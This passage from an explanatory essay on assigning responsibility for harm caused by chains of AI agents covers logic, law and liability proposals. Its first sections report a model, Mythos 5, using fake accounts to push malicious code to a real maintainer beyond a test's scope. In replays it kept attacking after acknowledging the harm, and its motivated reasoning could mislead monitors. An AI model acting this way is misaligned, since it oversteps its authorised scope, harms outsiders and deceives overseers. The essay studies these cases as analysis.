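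The maintainer was in much the same position as H in the storage case. If the maintainer had approved the code and so made some damage certain, that damage would have been attributable under stit to the maintainer alone. Hart and Honoré's doctrine gives a better answer, because approval obtained through fake accounts is not an informed choice and would not have relieved anyone earlier in the chain of responsibility.

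The institute is also part of the causal chain, since it could have prevented the attack by keeping the test offline. Bot Mutiny quotes the institute's admission that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that allowing internet access is no longer the institute's standard practice.

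Nobody disputed that Mythos 5 had submitted the code, but in August the institute was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, Axios reported. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The written record of its reasoning was also ambiguous, because it contained a refusal to continue that the institute's researchers think came from a separate model summarising the reasoning.

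### Running the attack again

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run to find out what had influenced the model. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers generated such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

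Like an orchestrator's brief, this kind of summary largely determines what the model knows when it continues. The unedited version described real people as simulated. The researchers corrected this in every replay and then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope or that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

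With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change. Even with 16 clarifications, it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

These edits are interventions in the sense used in structural causal models. Changing what the summary said about the maintainer made no visible difference to the attack, but adding an explicit order against it usually stopped it. The replays therefore count against the excuse that Mythos 5 attacked only because the summary misled it. They also show that prohibiting an act doesn't always prevent it, since some attacks went ahead despite the order, while running the test without internet access would have stopped them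 all.

Mythos 5 and five of the other six models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

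### Putting another model in the same position

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
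| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Testing different models in the same scenarios helps separate the model's contribution from the setting's. Most models rarely or never attempted delivery, so the setting alone does not explain Mythos 5's 60 percent rate. But low rates can have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its long reasoning before the test ended, and its rate might otherwise have been higher.

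### What a replay cannot settle

A replay samples new outputs, so it estimates how likely a model is to do something and does not reproduce the original run. Even if a model attacks in all 25 replays, its true attack rate could be about 89 percent, because a model with that rate would still do this about one time in twenty.

These replays began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared much of the attack, so they show that the model was hard to stop once it had started, but much less about why it started. In the original tests, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic. An investigator who wanted to test the earliest mistake, as Who&When's definition requires, would have to replay the run from an earlier point.

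A simulated environment may also change what a model does. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of the runs in the new scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation so often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a simulation in only 9 percent of its replays. No simulation could show how the real maintainer would have responded to more pressure, which would matter for dividing the blame if the attack had succeeded.

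Models may behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in 2 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned one much more often, and they also attacked less. The institute says it can't tell whether they are better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point in their reports, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

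The model's own explanations are weak evidence of why it acted. When asked, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments of this kind, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

In the 25 replays with every clarification, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn. The longer it went on attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed the tool results and found that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, evidence for a link in one, and neither in the other six. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, Mythos 5's stated belief was at least as much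 a result of the attack as a cause of it.

This makes tests that depend on knowledge difficult to apply. Epistemic stit gives each agent one set of situations that it cannot tell apart, but Mythos 5 said one thing when questioned and acted as if another were true. It may have known the maintainer was real and ignored this, or it may have lost track of the fact while working. The replays are compatible with both. For oversight, the difference may matter less than the risk that its reasoning misleads a reader. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

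The replays also don't cover the model's training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Testing that explanation would require Anthropic's training records, and perhaps training another version of the model with different rewards.

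## Who should answer for harm, and where should oversight sit?

Even a perfect record of a loss does not settle who should answer for it. The company in the storage case never touched the customer records, but it chose A, wrote A's standing instructions and decided how much time H had for each list. In a 2021 account of responsibility, Lorini and Sartor build on their idea of influence to explain what is wrong with having such power over other agents and not using it.

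### Failing to use control

On this account, one agent has *control* over what another does if it can influence the other's choice. An agent is *control-responsible* for a harm that another agent caused if it failed to use its control to prevent the harm. It is also *normatively responsible*, unless protecting something more important required it not to use that control.

In their example, a user of an online platform posts a false accusation against a neighbour and would delete it if the platform threatened to close the account. If the platform does nothing, it is control-responsible for the accusation staying up, even though the user wrote it. If the platform could have prevented such posts only by reading everyone's private messages, it may still be control-responsible, but it has an excuse, because failing to prevent them protected the privacy of all its users.

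In the storage case, A could have saved the records but may have had no control over B. A narrow brief would have kept the records safe whatever B did, so A would not have saved them by influencing B. But real orchestrators can choose from more than two briefs. If A could have written "check every file against the register", and B would have preferred to follow that instruction, A had control over B's check and did not use it. An investigator could test this by running B with that instruction in its brief. Whether A deserves blame is a separate question that depends partly on whether A knew the register existed.

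The company had control over more of the chain. It could have told A to mention the register in every brief and H to reject any list without proof of a check. If A and H would have followed these instructions, the company is control-responsible for the loss.

Saving a little time would not excuse skipping the check. Skipping it might be excusable if the full disk belonged to a hospital and was about to shut down its patient monitors, and the check would have taken an hour. Even then, the excuse fails if deleting the temporary files would have freed enough space, because the broad brief would have been unnecessary.

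Someone has to rank safety, privacy and speed before applying this excuse, and a company that does its own ranking will probably find its own failures excusable. A company can also give up control, for example by using a subagent that ignores instructions. It should still be held responsible, and it will be if the investigation goes back to when the company could have picked a more obedient subagent.

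### Blame without control

In practice, blame often goes to the person nearest the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had only limited control over a technical system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation instead of the human.

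One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they relied on the level in a different tank, concluded that there was too much water, and switched off the remaining pumps.

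Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading instruments and that managers had known about the clogging for weeks.

A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was careless, but Uber had designed a job that involved watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, and people are bad at such jobs.

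H could easily end up in the same position. H made the last choice, so stit attributes the loss to H alone, and the log has H's name next to "approved". But suppose H has to review 480 lists of 2,000 files each in an eight-hour day. That leaves one minute per list, or about 33 files a second. H has the power to reject any list but no real opportunity to find out which ones to reject. If managers also reprimand H for delays, H has little practical power to reject lists at all.

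Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, notes that a log of human overrides cannot show whether the reviewer exercised real judgment. The same is true of a log of approvals. The company could test H's review better by mixing in harmless dummy lists that contain protected records and counting how many H rejects. If H misses most of them, the company knows that H's approval is not working as a safeguard.

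### The school in Minab

A dispute over a missile strike shows how hard it can be to place responsibility in a long chain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts the toll at more than 170, mostly students. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that military intelligence had classified the site using outdated information.

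The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and helps staff plan strikes. Maven can suggest targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help.

Early reports blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The sources thought the military had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

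Later reports were less clear. Sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information. In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed among the causes reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,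 Stale Imagery* (2026).

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Even if it did, nobody has publicly established whether the recommendation made any difference or only repeated an error already in the database. It is also unclear what the person who approved the strike could see. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved.

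Blaming people may not rule out blaming AI. If an analyst failed to update the database and Maven then recommended the site based on that data, both could have been necessary for the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is still unclear whether that person had any reason to doubt the target. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. If CNN's sources are right, anyone who knew of the warnings and had the authority to order a recheck would have been better placed to prevent the deaths.

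The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* recommends that human analysts know when to question a machine's recommendations. This is sensible, but analysts also need time to question them and independent information to compare them with. Otherwise, the advice makes analysts take the blame for machine errors they had little chance of catching.

### Liability firebreaks

A person who gives a task to an AI assistant can't reasonably audit a subagent four steps down the chain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that responsibility may disappear along the way. They also worry that each agent will carry out any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, so that a small misunderstanding passes down the whole chain.

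They propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must do one of two things:

1. Accept full liability for everything that happens further down, and so in effect insure the user.
2. Stop and ask the human in charge for renewed authority.

An AI agent has no money, so in practice its operator or an insurer would have to accept the liability. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

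Suppose the company rents A from a vendor, and there is a firebreak where A briefs B. If the vendor accepts liability, the records may still be lost, but having to pay for them gives the vendor a reason to make A write narrower briefs. If the company runs A itself, accepting liability changes nothing, because the company would only be insuring itself.

If A stops and asks, someone at the company may remember the protected records, or may say yes without thinking. In the second case the loss would be the same, but there would be a clearer record of who authorised it.

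Stopping works only when doing nothing is safe. In the rescue variant, the records are already in danger and will be lost if B pauses for an answer. A firebreak would have to make B warn someone who could act in time. Accepting liability works better here, since B's operator would have to pay even though B alone could not have guaranteed the rescue. This does not remove the responsibility gap, but it means somebody compensates the customers.

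Operators will charge for the risk they take on at a firebreak, and a chain of ten agents with a firebreak at every link could send ten requests to the same person. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. They suggest letting routine tasks through and asking for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty is high. This requires agents to recognise risky tasks, and A may have failed to do so when it wrote the broad brief.

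### Chained obligations

Tomašev and colleagues make a related proposal that every agent should answer to whoever hired it. If a subcontractor's agent made a mistake, the contractor would be liable to the client and could then try to recover the money from the subcontractor. The contractor would also have to check the subcontractor's work and pass on signed evidence that it did. To make these promises credible, an agent's operator could put down a deposit, which it would lose if the agent failed.

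*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), written on behalf of the company Evolutionairy AI, sets out a detailed scheme for assigning responsibility. Before work starts, the parties sign a machine-readable contract that lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and what evidence will count. Afterwards, automated checkers and, where necessary, human arbiters decide whether the agent met its obligation, who was at fault and how large the loss was. The paper treats these questions as separate from whether the agent had permission to act. For example, an AI travel agent with permission to book a flight might pay an honest airline but book the wrong week.

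The protocol guarantees that no significant payment is based on weaker evidence than the parties agreed to accept. But good evidence is not enough to assign fault. In the storage case, the checkers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to blame the first of the three careless acts, the last, or all of them.

Chained obligations would make that decision easier if the contracts were specific. If B's contract required a check against the register, B's operator broke the contract and must pay A's operator, who must pay the company. If the contract required only a list of all old files, B did what its operator had promised, and A's operator cannot pass the loss on. This gives A's operator a good reason to write the check into the contract.

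In the rescue variant, B's operator would have broken a promise to flag endangered records. The operator could still argue that the breach caused no loss, because H would have ignored the flag. The contract could prevent this dispute by setting a fixed penalty for a missed flag, whatever H would have done. H's duty to confirm never arose, because there was no flag to confirm.

Such a chain works only while everyone in it can pay. If B's operator goes bankrupt, A's operator bears the loss. Deposits reduce this risk but tie up money, and small operators may not be able to afford them. The customers have no contract with either operator, so they still need a claim against the company.

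Holding someone accountable for harm also requires a way to identify who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to at least one legal person and lets that person withdraw its authority. They acknowledge that agents outside the register remain a problem, and people who intend harm have the least reason to register.

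### One accountable decision point

A company could instead give one person the power to decide the outcome. This resembles the elected dictatorship in Naumov and Tao's theorem, in which every decision path includes someone who could have guaranteed either outcome.

In the storage case, H already has enough power to prevent the loss, so the improvement would have to come from better conditions for using that power. H would need to see the brief, know whether B had run the check, have time to examine the list, and be free to reject it without a reprimand. In the rescue variant, the company would also have to let H save endangered records without waiting for a flag from B. H could then prevent the loss alone, which would close the responsibility gap.

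It would also give H much more work, because H would have to look for records at risk instead of waiting for B to find them. If H falls ill or falls behind, the whole system is delayed. If the company responds by speeding up the reviews, it creates another moral crumple zone.

It may therefore be better to move the decision to the person who sets the rules for the deletion tool, who could make T refuse to delete anything on the register of protected records. One careful decision would cover every future list and protect the customer records whatever A, B and H did. H could concentrate on unusual files that no rule covers. But the rule would depend on the register being complete and accurate, and it would sometimes block a deletion the company needed.

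Another option is to make mistakes reversible. T could keep deleted files for 30 days, which would give the company time to notice the loss, but the files would still take up disk space that the company wanted immediately. Delaying most other irreversible actions, such as sending money, causes fewer problems.

### The law in December 2026

The law has long held companies responsible for what their representatives do within their authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so this rule does not fit it neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can make binding contracts even if nobody reviewed the deal. If A bought more disk space without asking, the company would probably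 have to pay for it.

Responsibility for harm to outsiders is harder to assign. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong, but software cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so outsiders would usually have to show that a person or company was negligent or that a product was defective. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers can no longer use the unpredictability of agents as a defense. Published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so harm of this kind is foreseeable even when the details are not.

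Courts have decided few relevant cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than A or B.

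In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed in *Mobley v Workday* that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using them. "Agent" here refers to the company, not its software. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of making misleading statements about safety. The lawsuit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

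California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the storage case, the company could not escape a claim by saying that B had decided on its own to skip the check, but A's vendor could still argue that H was partly at fault. The law therefore stops defendants from using Hart and Honoré's doctrine to shift responsibility to an AI system's free choice, but still allows arguments about human choices.

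The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If a case is too technically complex for a claimant to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the maker of a defective agent could not owe less because a human reviewer was careless.

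Even so, the directive would probably not help in the storage case. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers the destruction of data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. A company's customer records would normally fail that condition. A person would have a much better claim if an AI agent had deleted their family photographs. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims for AI-related harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

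### Who should pay?

Lawyers and economists often ask who could have avoided the harm most cheaply, a test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For AI agents, this is often the *deployer*, the company that puts the agent into use. It decides what the agent can access, whether a person reviews its actions and whether there are backups. Victims can usually identify the deployer, and it profits from the agent's work.

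But a deployer may be unable to inspect the model it rents, and one hidden flaw could ruin a small business. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers, which would apply even without negligence, an open legal question. They warn that companies might avoid using agents if they could neither manage nor insure the risk.

*Developers* can change the model, and one correction can protect every deployer. Making them pay for harm would also encourage them to test before release. However, the developer of B's model could not have known that this company kept a register of protected records. A developer that had to pay for every local mistake would probably raise its prices or forbid useful work. A developer that had published its model's weights could not recall the copies.

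Some harm starts with what users ask for. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they could delegate to an AI with a vague setting such as "maximize profit". Making users pay for the resulting harm would discourage such cheating, but applying the same rule to ordinary requests would punish people for events they could neither see nor control. For example, a person who asks an assistant to book a holiday should not have to pay because a subagent damaged a hotel's database.

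A *shared fund*, paid for by the industry, could compensate victims without anyone having to work out who in the chain caused the harm. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines this way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose. A fund would be especially useful when the responsible company is bankrupt or impossible to identify. However, careful companies would pay for harm caused by careless ones. Charging companies according to their accident records would help, but the fund would then have to decide which company was responsible for each accident, as it was meant to avoid doing.

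In the storage case, it seems fairest for customers to claim from the company, since it set up the chain and holds the logs. They would then not have to work out which link had failed before being compensated. The company could try to recover the money from A's vendor or B's, depending on what their contracts required and whether either agent was defective. Paying customers first would be hard on a small, careful company that had rented a bad agent, so it would make sense to require deployers to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers.
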